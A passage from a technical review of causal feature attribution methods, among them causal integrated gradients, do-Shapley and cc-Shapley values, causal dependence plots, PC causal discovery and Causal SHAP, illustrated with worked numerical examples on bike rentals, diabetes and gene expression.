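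In the running example, the slope of f in x₂ is 2 and the slope of the surrogate is 0.5. As X₁ moves from 0 to 4, the surrogate predicts that X₂ moves from 0 to 2. X₂ actually moves to 3, so it keeps the credit for the remaining 1:

- X₂ gets 2 · (3 − 2) = 2.
- X₁ gets 2 · 0.5 · 4 = 4, all of it indirect.

Causal Shapley values give (2, 4) for the same chain because they attribute only half of the season's indirect effect to the season, while causal integrated gradients attributes all of it to the season.

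On longer chains, the result of causal integrated gradients depends on how many arrows it follows. Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on a chain of four identical copies, X₁ to X₄, with a model that uses only X₄, and it gave credit to the whole path. The simplest version of causal integrated gradients follows one arrow back from X₄ and would give all the credit to X₃, while the two-arrow version would give it all to X₂. In theory the method can follow any number of arrows, but the implementation stops at two, which Michiels and colleagues found enough for their experiments.

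### Accuracy and speed with up to 1,000 inputs

The first test used simulated data with 100 to 1,000 inputs and a known SCM. The outcome was a weighted sum of a random fifth of the inputs plus noise, and the model was a Lasso. For each of 100 cases, Michiels and colleagues ranked the inputs by attribution and compared that ranking with the ranking by true causal effect. They defined an input's effect as the change in the expected prediction when that input moves from its baseline to its actual value and the other sources stay fixed.

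For inputs that are sources, causal integrated gradients had a "near-perfect" rank correlation. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal integrated gradients was also the most accurate over all inputs together. It took minutes to run, compared with hours for causal Shapley values, although ordinary integrated gradients was faster still.

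The advantage in speed is more convincing than the small advantage in accuracy. To keep causal Shapley values feasible, the researchers sampled only 10 orders and 50 background cases, and only 4 orders and 10 background cases when there were 464 or more inputs. They also measured accuracy against total effects, which suits a method that passes on the whole indirect effect. The test used a Lasso, which is linear, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on models with interactions.

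In the main test, both causal methods used the true mechanisms, which a real user would not know. Michiels and colleagues repeated the test with surrogates fitted to data and found little difference.

A variant that averages over several baselines did worse with the same amount of computation. It had only 10 steps per baseline instead of 100, which was too few to follow the path accurately.

### Two studies of gene activity

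Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off, so they are natural candidates for root causes. Michiels and colleagues simulated up to 10,000 cells with about 2,400 genes and trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. They then checked whether the transcription factors that drove the simulated development ranked highest in the attributions.

Causal integrated gradients scored about 98 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100. The best of the other methods was a version of SHAP that groups correlated genes. The full calculation for up to 3,000 cells took 29 minutes, including 21 to fit the surrogates. Causal and conditional Shapley values were too slow to include.

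The researchers compared cells in six stages of development to test whether the method simply favours genes near the top of the causal graph, which none of the competing methods had. The graph is the same for all cells, but different transcription factors drive each stage. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right factors significantly higher in all six stages, DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) in two, and ordinary integrated gradients in none. This is good evidence that the method's rankings don't depend only on the graph.

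The second study used real blood cells from eight lupus patients, with and without exposure to interferon-β, a protein that triggers an antiviral response. A neural network predicted from 6,941 genes whether a cell had been exposed. The causal graph came from OmniPath, a database of known interactions between genes. The graph contained cycles, because genes can regulate each other, and the researchers had to delete 399 of its 12,136 arrows to remove them.

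No one knows the true causes here, so the researchers used two substitutes for them. One was a set of transcription factors whose target genes responded to the interferon, according to a network that separate software inferred from the data. By this measure, causal integrated gradients scored highest, at two to three times the scores of DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients.

The other measure was how many of the top-ranked genes were differentially expressed, meaning their activity differed between exposed and unexposed cells. Causal integrated gradients did worse on this measure, with 34% to 52% of its top ten genes differentially expressed, depending on the cell type, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods. The gap narrowed further down the ranking but remained among the top 250 genes.

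Michiels and colleagues explain that the genes which start a response are rarely the ones whose activity changes most. This is plausible, and it fits what the method does in the chain, where credit moves from X₂ to X₁. But one could easily give the same explanation for a bad ranking. Experiments that switch off the top-ranked genes would test whether those genes start the response, and the researchers recommend experimental validation. A biologist who only wants to know which genes responded should use a method without the graph.

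### Plotting the total effect of an input

The partial dependence plot is the standard way to show how the prediction depends on an input over its whole range, whereas an attribution explains one case. For each value of the input, the plot shows the average prediction when the input is set to that value and the other inputs are drawn from their overall distribution. This is the marginal rule with one input fixed, so it leaves out indirect effects.

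*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus et al., 2024) contrasts changing one input while holding the others fixed with total dependence, in which the others respond to the change. In its example, parental income affects school funding, and the model predicts graduates' salaries from both.

Suppose that an extra $1,000 of parental income raises funding by $50 per pupil, and that the model subtracts $100 from the predicted salary for each extra $1,000 of income and adds $4 for each extra dollar of funding per pupil. The partial dependence plot for income slopes downwards by $100 for each $1,000. The total dependence plot slopes upwards by $100, because the extra $50 of funding adds $200 to the prediction. The partial dependence plot shows how predictions change if someone edits the income field, while the total dependence plot shows how they change if parents earn more.

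With a linear model, the two slopes fully describe the effects. A plot is more useful when the effect varies with the input's value, for example if funding stops rising once income passes a certain level. An attribution for one school would not reveal that.

An average curve requires the graph and an estimate of how each input responds to its direct causes. To get a curve for one school, one must also work out the school's noise, meaning whatever made its funding higher or lower than expected from the parents' income, and keep it fixed while income changes. This generally requires a full SCM.

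### What the graph has to be joined with

None of these methods can run on the graph alone. They differ in what the user has to estimate for each input:

| Method | What the user adds to the graph |
|---|---|
| Shapley Flow | A fitted mechanism and the noise in each case |
| DAG-SHAP | The distribution of the input given its direct causes |
| Causal integrated gradients | The average of the input given its direct causes |
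| Total dependence, average curve | The distribution of the input given its direct causes |
| Total dependence, single case | A full SCM |

Shapley Flow also comes close to requiring a full SCM. Wang and colleagues train an XGBoost model to predict each input from its direct causes and treat the prediction error as noise. The result is an estimated SCM that assumes additive noise for continuous inputs.

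As the researchers apply them, the three attribution methods all assume there are no hidden confounders, and so do the plots if their mechanisms are fitted the same way. Predicting an input from its direct causes reveals their effect only if nothing unmeasured affects both. In the example with obesity and sleep apnoea, a hidden genetic predisposition produced the whole correlation. A user who drew an arrow from obesity to apnoea would fit a slope of 0.5, and all three attribution methods would give that arrow a credit of 4, although the correct credit is 0. Causal Shapley values can at least represent this case, because the user can declare a confounder within a group.

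Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that a better surrogate can't fix the problem. They also tested their method on graphs with missing, reversed and added arrows.

Even with the right graph, the total for an input may not show how the model works. Suppose that X₁ causes X₂ and that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. The earlier models f = x₁ and g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ then give the same output in every possible case. When both inputs are 1, DAG-SHAP gives X₁ a total of ½ and X₂ a total of 0 for both models. Their total dependence plots for X₁ are also identical, so neither result shows that g has a coefficient of −10 on x₂.

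The credit assigned to individual arrows does show the difference between f and g. For f, the direct arrow from X₁ gets ½ and the path through X₂ gets 0. For g, they get 5.5 and −5 with both Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP. Causal integrated gradients separates direct from indirect credit in the same way, although Michiels and colleagues say the method isn't meant for debugging a model's peculiarities.

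## Methods that explain the outcome instead of the model's prediction

When a Shapley value credits the season for its effect on the temperature, it is usually crediting a change in the *predicted* number of bike rentals. A city planner cares about the actual number. To explain that, one replaces the prediction f(X) in the value function with the outcome Y:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] \quad\text{in place of}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

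The formulas look almost the same, but the new one requires more causal knowledge. A model's output always has a known place in the causal graph, because the inputs are its only direct causes and it affects none of them. With a real-world outcome, the user has to know whether the outcome affects any of the inputs, and whether anything unmeasured affects both the outcome and an input.

Hidden causes can make an explanation of the outcome differ from an explanation of the prediction, even when the model predicts as well as possible. Suppose f = 2x₂ is the best possible prediction of rentals from the temperature, but half of the association comes from sunshine, which isn't in the data and both warms the day and attracts cyclists. On a day with x₂ = 3, the prediction is 6 above average. If somebody could set the temperature to 3 without changing the sunshine, actual rentals would rise by only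 3. The attributions should therefore add up to 6 if they explain the prediction, but to 3 if they explain the outcome.

### do-Shapley values

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, put this value function into the usual Shapley formula and call the result the do-Shapley value. They note that it has the same form as the causal Shapley value of Heskes and colleagues, and that the two are identical when Y is a model's output. Some later papers use the two names interchangeably.

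They derive the do-Shapley value from four requirements:

- The scores add up to the effect of setting all the inputs, E[Y | do(x)], measured from the average outcome.
- An input gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whatever else one has set.
- Two inputs get equal scores if setting either of them always has the same effect on Y.
- For any group of inputs, the sum of their scores approximates the effect of setting that group, in the sense of a weighted least-squares fit.

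The paper proves that only the do-Shapley value meets all four requirements. Unlike Shapley's theorem, this one doesn't take a value function as given. But each requirement already mentions do(), so the theorem is no reason to use the do-Shapley value to measure anything other than the effects of interventions.

### When ordinary data are enough

Unlike a model, the real world can't be rerun with whatever inputs we choose, so the effects of interventions on Y usually have to be estimated from data on past cases. This is possible only if those effects are identifiable.

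Jung and colleagues show that it is guaranteed if no variable shares a hidden cause with a variable it directly affects. This includes indirect sharing, where a chain of hidden causes links the two through other variables. The condition allows a hidden predisposition that causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, as long as neither affects the other. If obesity also worsens apnoea, the condition fails, and the data can't separate the effect of obesity from that of the predisposition. Temperature and rentals in the sunshine example violate the condition in the same way.

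With 20 inputs there are over a million sets to intervene on, and checking each separately would take too long. Jung and colleagues' condition can be checked by searching the graph, but the do-Shapley values may still be identifiable in some graphs that violate it. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove that if every input affects the outcome, directly or indirectly, the do-Shapley values are identifiable exactly when the effect of setting each input *on its own* is identifiable. Twenty inputs therefore need 20 checks, which existing algorithms can do before anyone trains a model.

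### Three ways to estimate an effect

Jung and colleagues offer three estimators for v(S), which are easiest to understand with one input and made-up numbers. Suppose we have data on 50 summer days, 40 of them warm, and 50 winter days, 10 of them warm. Warm days have 7,000 rentals in summer and 5,000 in winter. We want to estimate how many rentals there would be per day, on average, if every day were warm.

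The average over the warm days is 6,600, which is too high because most of them are in summer. The right answer gives the seasons equal weight, which makes it 6,000. The estimators reach it as follows:

- Weighting. Count each warm day in proportion to how unusual warmth was in its season. A warm summer day had a probability of 0.8 and counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, while a warm winter day counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The estimate is (40 · 1.25 · 7,000 + 10 · 5 · 5,000)/100 = 6,000.
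- Regression. Fit a model that predicts rentals from season and warmth, switch all 100 days to warm, and average its predictions: (50 · 7,000 + 50 · 5,000)/100 = 6,000.
- Both combined. Take the regression estimate and add the weighted average of the regression's errors on the days that really were warm.

The combination is doubly robust: with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the weights or the regression is right. Suppose the regression ignores the season and predicts 6,600 for every warm day, which is 400 too low in summer and 1,600 too high in winter. The weighted average of the errors is (40 · 1.25 · 400 − 10 · 5 · 1,600)/100 = −600, which lowers the estimate from 6,600 to the correct 6,000. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, there are no errors to average and the estimate stays at 6,000.

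With more inputs, the weights and regressions must follow the causal order, and the procedure repeats the estimate for many sets of inputs along randomly drawn orders. To avoid overfitting, it fits the weights and regressions on half the data, computes the estimate on the other half, then swaps the halves. All inputs must be discrete.

The simulations were small. They used three binary inputs and the outcome

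$$Y = 3V_1 + 0.4V_2 + V_3 + \text{noise}$$

with between 100 and 1,000 cases, and repeated each test on 50 random datasets. When all the fitted parts were accurate, the three estimators did about equally well. When the researchers added errors to the fitted parts, the combined estimator converged fastest and varied least. It also still converged when they deliberately misspecified either the weights or the regression.

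They then compared how well the combined estimator and conditional Shapley values reproduced the true do-Shapley ranking of the inputs. A rank correlation of 1 means the same ranking, and −1 means the reverse:

| Causal structure | Combined do-Shapley estimator | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Some hidden common causes | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| No input affects another | 0.93 | 0.52 |

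This comparison, like the earlier ones, uses one side's definition to determine the right answers. It is somewhat more informative than they are because an experiment could check the effect of an intervention on Y. The negative correlations mean that someone who used conditional scores to decide which of these inputs to change would often start with the wrong one.

Jung and colleagues built estimators only for graphs without hidden causes and for graphs in which no input affects another. They knew of no suitable general estimator for the other graphs that meet their condition.

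### One fitted model for every intervention

Each set of inputs can require its own formula, with its own weights or regressions to fit. That is tolerable for three inputs, but not for twenty. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, avoid this by fitting a single SCM and simulating all the interventions with it:

1. Write down the causal graph, including any hidden common causes.
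2. Give each variable a flexible mechanism, such as a neural network, and train the mechanisms until the simulated data match the real data.
3. To compute v(S), set the inputs in S to their actual values, simulate many cases, and average the outcome.

It may seem that this needs the true mechanisms, which are much harder to know than the graph. It doesn't, as long as the effects are identifiable. An identifiable effect depends only on the graph and the distribution of the observed data, so any two SCMs that agree on both must give the same answer, even if their mechanisms and noise are different. The fitted SCM can therefore be wrong about how the world works in detail and still be right about these averages. (This guarantee doesn't extend to questions about what would have happened in one particular case.)

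Parafita and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with a known SCM, using four kinds of fitted SCM and 30 repetitions. The better a fitted SCM matched the data, the closer its do-Shapley values were to the true ones. A linear SCM gave inaccurate values because it couldn't match the data. The flexible SCMs gave accurate ones, even when the researchers hid a common cause of two variables.

This generality means losing the double robustness of the combined estimator. If the fitted mechanisms are wrong, no second component corrects them, and an error early in the graph can spread to all downstream variables.

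The do-Shapley values add up to the difference between the expected outcome and the average, so they don't explain why the actual outcome differs from the expected one. If the inputs on a given day lead us to expect 6,000 rentals and there were 6,300, the scores don't account for the other 300. Parafita and colleagues prove that one can assign this remainder to noise, as one more contributor, without changing the other scores. This requires that the noise in Y is additive and that Y shares no hidden causes with the other variables.

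### Skipping redundant interventions

Explaining the outcome can take less computation than explaining a model, because some inputs can be dropped from a set without changing its value. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so v({A, B}) equals v({B}). More generally, an input can be dropped if every path from it to the outcome passes through other members of the set.

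Parafita and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reduces each set in this way and stores the results, so that sets with the same effect need only one simulation. They tested it on random graphs with up to 20 inputs. On large graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of existing, it avoided about 90% of the simulations. On a somewhat denser graph, it ran about ten times as fast as simulating every set, and twice as fast as only storing repeated results.

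The gain was smaller on a graph with 100 inputs, because random orders rarely lead to the same set twice. Explaining one case with 1,000 sampled orders took 21 minutes 14 seconds with storing and 26 minutes 1 second without it. Training the SCM, which had linear mechanisms, took 16 seconds, but the most complex SCMs elsewhere in the paper took half an hour.

Witter and colleagues go further and find all the groups of equivalent sets directly from the graph. The exact Shapley value is then a weighted sum with one term per group, and the running time is proportional to the number of groups. The saving depends on the graph. If 20 inputs form a single chain, the 1,048,576 sets fall into 21 groups. The empty set is one group, and the other sets are grouped by which fixed input comes last in the chain. If all 20 inputs affect the outcome directly, no two sets are equivalent and there is no saving.

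If there are too many groups to evaluate, the method samples them without evaluating any group twice. In tests based on the TALENT collection of tabular datasets, its error dropped to the computer's rounding error once it had evaluated every group. Two leading estimators that ignore the graph were still inexact after twice as many evaluations.

The researchers counted the groups on 156 datasets and often found far fewer than in the worst case. An algorithm estimated the causal graphs from the data, and the researchers treated these estimates as true. The tests therefore measure how quickly and accurately do-Shapley values can be computed for a given graph, but don't show that the resulting explanations are correct.

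### When the outcome causes an input

Everything in this section so far assumes that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features. In medicine it often does, because doctors predict a disease from the symptoms it causes. The breakfast example has this structure. In its equation for glucose, diabetes adds 40 to the reading and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4.

Suppose a patient ate a large breakfast (a carbohydrate value of 110) and has a reading of 150. Among patients who ate an average breakfast, readings average 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so a reading of 150 would suggest diabetes. Among patients who ate as much as this one, the averages are 129 and 169. A reading of 150 is about halfway between them, so it is weak evidence either way.

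A model that has learned the relationship perfectly will therefore estimate a risk of 92% from the glucose reading alone, but only 21% from the reading and the breakfast together. Since 15% of all patients have diabetes, the amount to explain is 0.06. From the equation, one can work out how different methods divide it:

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | −0.41 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
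| Conditional Shapley values | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| do-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The first three methods make the large breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe find the same pattern across simulated patients. The breakfast's score was lower for patients who ate more carbohydrate.

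The cause is collider bias, a distortion that arises here because holding glucose at an observed value links breakfast to diabetes. Learning only the breakfast leaves the estimated risk at 15%, but learning it after glucose lowers the risk from 92% to 21%. The −0.36 is the average of these two changes, 0 and −0.71.

Using do() doesn't help explain the outcome as long as the target is the model's prediction. Causal Shapley values are based on how f's output changes when someone sets the glucose reading to 150. The predicted risk of diabetes still rises with the reading and falls if the patient has eaten breakfast, because breakfast is another explanation for a high reading.

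When the target is the outcome, do() removes the negative score, but it also removes every other score. Neither eating breakfast nor changing a glucose reading causes diabetes, so both do-Shapley values are zero. This is correct, and useful to a doctor who wants to cure the disease. But it doesn't help with detecting it, because the glucose reading, the most informative test, gets the same score as breakfast, which is irrelevant.

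### Observing one input and setting the rest

Martin and Haufe want a score that recognises symptoms but isn't misled by colliders. Their solution treats the input under study differently from the other inputs, which they call its context. One observes the input under study and intervenes on the context:

$$\phi^{cc}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid x_i, do(x_S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(x_S)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

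This is the cc-Shapley value, where "cc" stands for "causal context". To score the breakfast, suppose somebody sets the glucose reading to 150. The reading then no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so observing a large breakfast leaves the risk at 15%. The breakfast gets a score of zero in both orders.

The method scores glucose by observing it, so glucose still counts as evidence. Observing the glucose reading alone raises the estimated risk from 15% to 92%, a change of 0.77. If someone has first set the breakfast to 110, observing the reading raises the risk from 15% to 21%, a change of 0.06. The average of these two changes is the 0.42 in the table.

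Martin and Haufe prove that this works in general. If the graph has no open path between an input and the outcome, that input's cc-Shapley value is zero, whatever the context. A path is open if information can flow along it, and a collider closes a path unless someone observes the collider or one of its effects. The proof relies on the fact that intervening on a context variable, unlike observing it, can't open a path, because it only removes arrows from the graph.

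Scoring each input separately would also avoid collider bias, but it misses inputs that are informative only in combination, such as the two inputs of XOR. Because cc-Shapley values keep the context, they can still credit such inputs.

The main drawback is that the scores no longer add up. In the example they sum to 0.42, though there was only 0.06 to explain. The Shapley formula guarantees the right sum only if a single function v assigns a value to every set of inputs, and here the value depends on which input is under study. So one can't read 0.42 as glucose's share of the patient's risk. It is the average of how alarming the reading is when the breakfast is unknown and when it is known. These two values differ greatly for this patient, and a doctor would probably rather see both.

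Asymmetric Shapley values give a simpler result here. Breakfast comes before glucose in the causal order, so it goes first and gets 0, and glucose gets the remaining 0.06. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this but object to how the method treats chains. Suppose diabetes raises glucose, and high glucose makes the patient thirsty. Glucose then goes first, and thirst gets 0 because it adds nothing once glucose is known. If the chain ran the other way, from thirst through glucose to diabetes, thirst would go first and get credit. They consider this inconsistent, but whether it is a flaw seems debatable, since a doctor who already knows the patient's glucose level learns nothing more about diabetes from the thirst.

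### How cc-Shapley values did in tests

In one experiment, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear SCMs with eight inputs and measured how the importance of one input changed when they added another as context. As the theory predicts, when the context variable was mostly a collider, observing it often changed the importance a lot, while intervening on it left the importance almost unchanged.

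In another example, simulated patients skipped breakfast as instructed, and the inputs were body mass index, average blood sugar and current blood glucose. In this simulation, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. But the ordinary Shapley values made a high index appear to lower the risk, because both blood measurements are colliders between body mass index and diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of body mass index is the risk at the patient's index minus the average risk, or about 0.14 for an index of 35.

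This mistake is more serious than the one about breakfast. Few people would believe that one large breakfast prevents diabetes, but in a less familiar field, a researcher could easily publish the claim that a harmful factor is protective.

The only real data came from a well-known study of signalling proteins in cells. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the levels of seven others, with a published causal graph covering all eight. When the other proteins are ignored, a high level of the protein PKC goes with a slightly higher level of PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Another protein, P38, showed a similar difference.

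This is weak evidence that the cc-Shapley values are right. The researchers fitted an SCM to the data using the published graph, then computed both sets of scores on cases simulated from that SCM. If the graph is wrong, the simulated cases are wrong too. The sign of the association for a protein considered alone is a reasonable check for collider bias, but it can't establish which scores are correct for real cells.

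The method also assumes that the graph is complete, with no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe call the equivalent assumption about the noise "typically an oversimplification". It is a strong assumption in medicine, where age, diet and genes affect almost everything and data often include only some of them. Computing the scores is also slow, because each input needs two fitted models for every possible context.

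### The negative score is true of the model

The score of −0.36 for the larger breakfast accurately describes the model's behaviour. The best possible model lowers its prediction when the breakfast entry rises and the glucose reading stays at 150. At that reading, the estimated risk is over 99% for an average breakfast of 60 and 21% for a breakfast of 110. Removing the breakfast field because of this score would make the model's predictions worse.

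The score is false only if it is read as a statement about the world. Martin and Haufe argue that ordinary Shapley values are unsuitable both for checking models and for scientific discovery. Their argument is convincing for discovery but weaker for checking models, because an auditor needs to know that the model uses the breakfast, and the cc-Shapley value of zero would hide this.

### When a model explanation can be read causally

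Many people use ordinary explanations to learn about the world anyway, and sometimes this works. The simplest favourable case appears in Jung and colleagues. If no input affects another, the outcome affects no input, and no hidden cause affects both an input and the outcome, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(x_S)\bigr] = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}\bigr]\,P(x_{\bar S})$$

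The right-hand side is the marginal rule applied to a perfectly accurate model, so under these conditions that model's marginal Shapley values are do-Shapley values. Hidden causes may still correlate the inputs, but they must affect the outcome only through those inputs. Few datasets meet these conditions, but weaker assumptions are enough for a user who cares about only one input.

Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie worked out that case for partial dependence plots in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019). They noticed that the formula for the plot is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for estimating causal effects. For an accurate model, the plot for one input therefore shows the effect of setting that input on the outcome if the *other* inputs meet the back-door condition:

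- None of them is an effect of the input under study.
- Together they block every back-door path, meaning every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the input under study. In practice, they have to account for all the common causes of that input and the outcome.

The earlier regression estimate of rentals on warm days is one point on such a plot. It is valid for temperature because season comes before temperature and is the only common cause in the example. A plot for season from the same model fails the condition because temperature is an effect of season. A plot for the breakfast fails it badly because the other input, glucose, is an effect of both the breakfast and the disease. The same model can therefore produce some plots that have a causal meaning and some that don't, and the plots themselves don't show which are which.

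If changing one input of a single case, with the others held fixed, changes a model's prediction, that input may be a direct cause of the outcome. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) studies when this inference is sound. For an accurate model, it is sound if the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects, and nothing hidden affects both the outcome and an input. Under these conditions, the other inputs add no information about the outcome once the direct causes are fixed, so an accurate model doesn't respond to them. The argument fails if the inputs include an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, or leave out a common cause of the outcome and an input.

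The SHAP project itself warns users about this in *Be Careful When Interpreting Predictive Models in Search of Causal Insights* (2021). Its example is a software company that predicts which customers will renew their subscriptions from inputs such as discounts, sales calls, monthly usage and reported bugs. According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This is not a reason to add bugs, because customers who badly need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, and the company does not measure need.

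This effect can be strong. Suppose half of the customers have a high need, and 80% of these report bugs, compared with 20% of the others. Running into bugs lowers the chance of renewal by 5 percentage points in both groups, from 90% to 85% with a high need and from 45% to 40% with a low one. Then 76% of the customers who reported bugs renew (0.8 · 85% + 0.2 · 40%), but only 54% of those who didn't (0.2 · 90% + 0.8 · 45%). An accurate model without a field for need will therefore predict a chance of renewal 22 points higher for customers who report bugs than for those who don't, although bugs make renewal less likely in both groups.

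Switching from the marginal to the conditional rule, or adding a causal order of the inputs, can't fix this, because the missing variable is not an input. Using do-Shapley values can't fix it either, but they come with a check that detects the problem. If the company draws need in its causal graph as a hidden cause of both bug reports and renewals, the effect of bugs on renewals is not identifiable, and the calculation should stop. The company would have to measure need, perhaps with a customer survey, or run an experiment, such as fixing the known bugs for a random half of its customers first.

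## What happens when the causal graph is learned from data or wrong

The software company can draw its causal graph because its staff know roughly why customers renew. Users who know less about their inputs have to take a graph from somebody else or estimate one from data, and either can be wrong.

### Where graphs come from

Heskes and colleagues ordered the bike rental inputs by common sense, and an expert can do the same for a few dozen inputs in a familiar field. Nobody can do this for thousands of genes, so Michiels and colleagues took their graph from OmniPath, which collects published knowledge. But such a database describes genes in general, so a link that exists in one type of cell may be absent in another.

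Language models could also propose causal graphs, since their training data include much of the same literature. No one seems to have published a test of feature attributions that use such a graph.

The remaining source is causal discovery, which infers the graph from a table of past cases. Most discovery algorithms look for patterns of independence that some graphs imply and others don't.

### How the PC algorithm works

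The best-known discovery algorithm is PC, short for the first names of two of its developers, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose we record breakfast, diabetes, glucose and thirst for many patients. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, and glucose raises thirst, but the algorithm doesn't know any of this. It proceeds as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables. Four variables have six pairs.
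2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated across the population, so their link goes.
3. Delete the link between any two variables that become independent once a third is held fixed, then once two others are, and so on. Thirst is correlated with both breakfast and diabetes, but not among patients with the same glucose reading, so both links go. Only the three links to glucose remain.
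4. Look for colliders. Breakfast and diabetes are both linked to glucose but not to each other, and they were independent *without* holding glucose fixed. If glucose were their common cause or a step between them, they would be correlated. Both arrows must therefore point into glucose.
5. Work out which other directions follow. An arrow from thirst to glucose would make glucose a collider between thirst and breakfast, and holding a collider fixed creates an association instead of removing one. The arrow must go from glucose to thirst.

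Four variables allow 543 different graphs without cycles, and here only the correct one is left. Martin and Haufe write that correcting misleading attributions in such problems requires causal knowledge. In this example PC gets that knowledge from the data, but it needs assumptions that the data can't fully check:

- No two variables share a hidden cause.
- Every independence in the data reflects a missing link. This assumption, called faithfulness, fails in the earlier example where the second input equals the first multiplied by a coin flip. The first input affects the second, yet the two are independent, so PC would delete the arrow.
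- The independence tests give the right answers. With few cases, a test can miss a weak correlation and delete a real link, and the later steps then build on the mistake.

### Why several graphs usually survive

In the running example, the only data are two correlated inputs. PC keeps the link between them because they are correlated, but it returns the link without a direction because there is no third variable to form a collider.

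Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and data of this kind can't distinguish between them. Here the class contains the chain and the fork. PC also excludes the hidden confounder and mutual influence, but by assumption, not because of evidence. Excluding them doesn't narrow the range of scores, because the causal Shapley values are still (2, 4) for the chain and (0, 6) for the fork, the only two results among the original four graphs.

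Adding a third variable helps determine the direction of the links only if the three variables form a collider. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) gives the standard counterexample: X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the same chain reversed, and a fork with X₂ in the middle all imply the same independences. The class of graphs that imply the same independences can also be very large. If the PC algorithm can't delete any link among seven inputs, each of the 5,040 ways to order them gives a graph that fits equally well.

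Stronger assumptions can single out one graph. Bucur mentions a study that used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to get a complete graph for causal Shapley values. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise. Under these assumptions, a regression in the wrong direction can be detected because its errors still depend on the input. In the running example, both inputs are Gaussian, so both directions fit equally well and the algorithm cannot determine which is correct.

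Another option is to learn only part of the graph. The method in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* needs only the variables directly linked to the outcome. An algorithm can find these faster and more reliably than the whole graph. The method requires that none of them is an effect of the outcome, so it would not suit the glucose reading.

### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine discovery and attribution in one procedure:

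1. Run PC on the inputs and the outcome Y.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression in every surviving graph, using an algorithm called IDA, and average the estimates.
3. For each input, multiply the strengths along every path to Y and add up the paths. The result is the input's total effect, Wᵢ.
4. Turn the effects into weights, γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ|Wⱼ|.
5. Compute a causal Shapley value φᵢ for each input using the learned graph, and multiply it by the weight.
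6. Rescale the results so that they add up to f(x) − f₀.

In one formula, the score is

$$\gamma_i\,\phi_i \times \frac{f(x) - f_0}{\sum_j \gamma_j\,\phi_j}$$

The averaging in step 2 hides the uncertainty about the graph. If PC leaves the link between season and temperature without a direction, the effect of season on temperature is 0.5 in one graph and 0 in the other. The average is 0.25, which is wrong for both graphs.

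Ng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated patients. Smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, while coffee has no effect on the risk. PC recovered this graph from the data. The reference scores are ordinary SHAP values with coffee left out of the inputs:

| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.22 | 0.25 | – |
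| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |
| Conditional | 2.01 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.16 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 |

Causal SHAP is clearly closest to the reference, whether the error is measured as a root mean square or as a sum of squares. (The paper labels its figures as root mean squared errors, but most are sums of squared errors over smoking and stress alone.) However, the choice of reference favours methods that give coffee a score of zero. Kernel SHAP uses the marginal rule, so its score of 1.95 for coffee suggests that the trained model does respond to the coffee input. Causal SHAP's score of zero is right in that coffee does not cause lung cancer, but it does not show any such response in the model.

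In a second simulation, diet and sleep affected the risk of heart disease through body mass index. For diet, Causal SHAP (0.24) was closer to the reference value of 0.55 than Shapley Flow (2.40). For sleep, Shapley Flow (3.93) was closer to the reference value of 3.64 than Causal SHAP (2.24). The comparison left out body mass index, the direct cause, because its reference value was hard to interpret.

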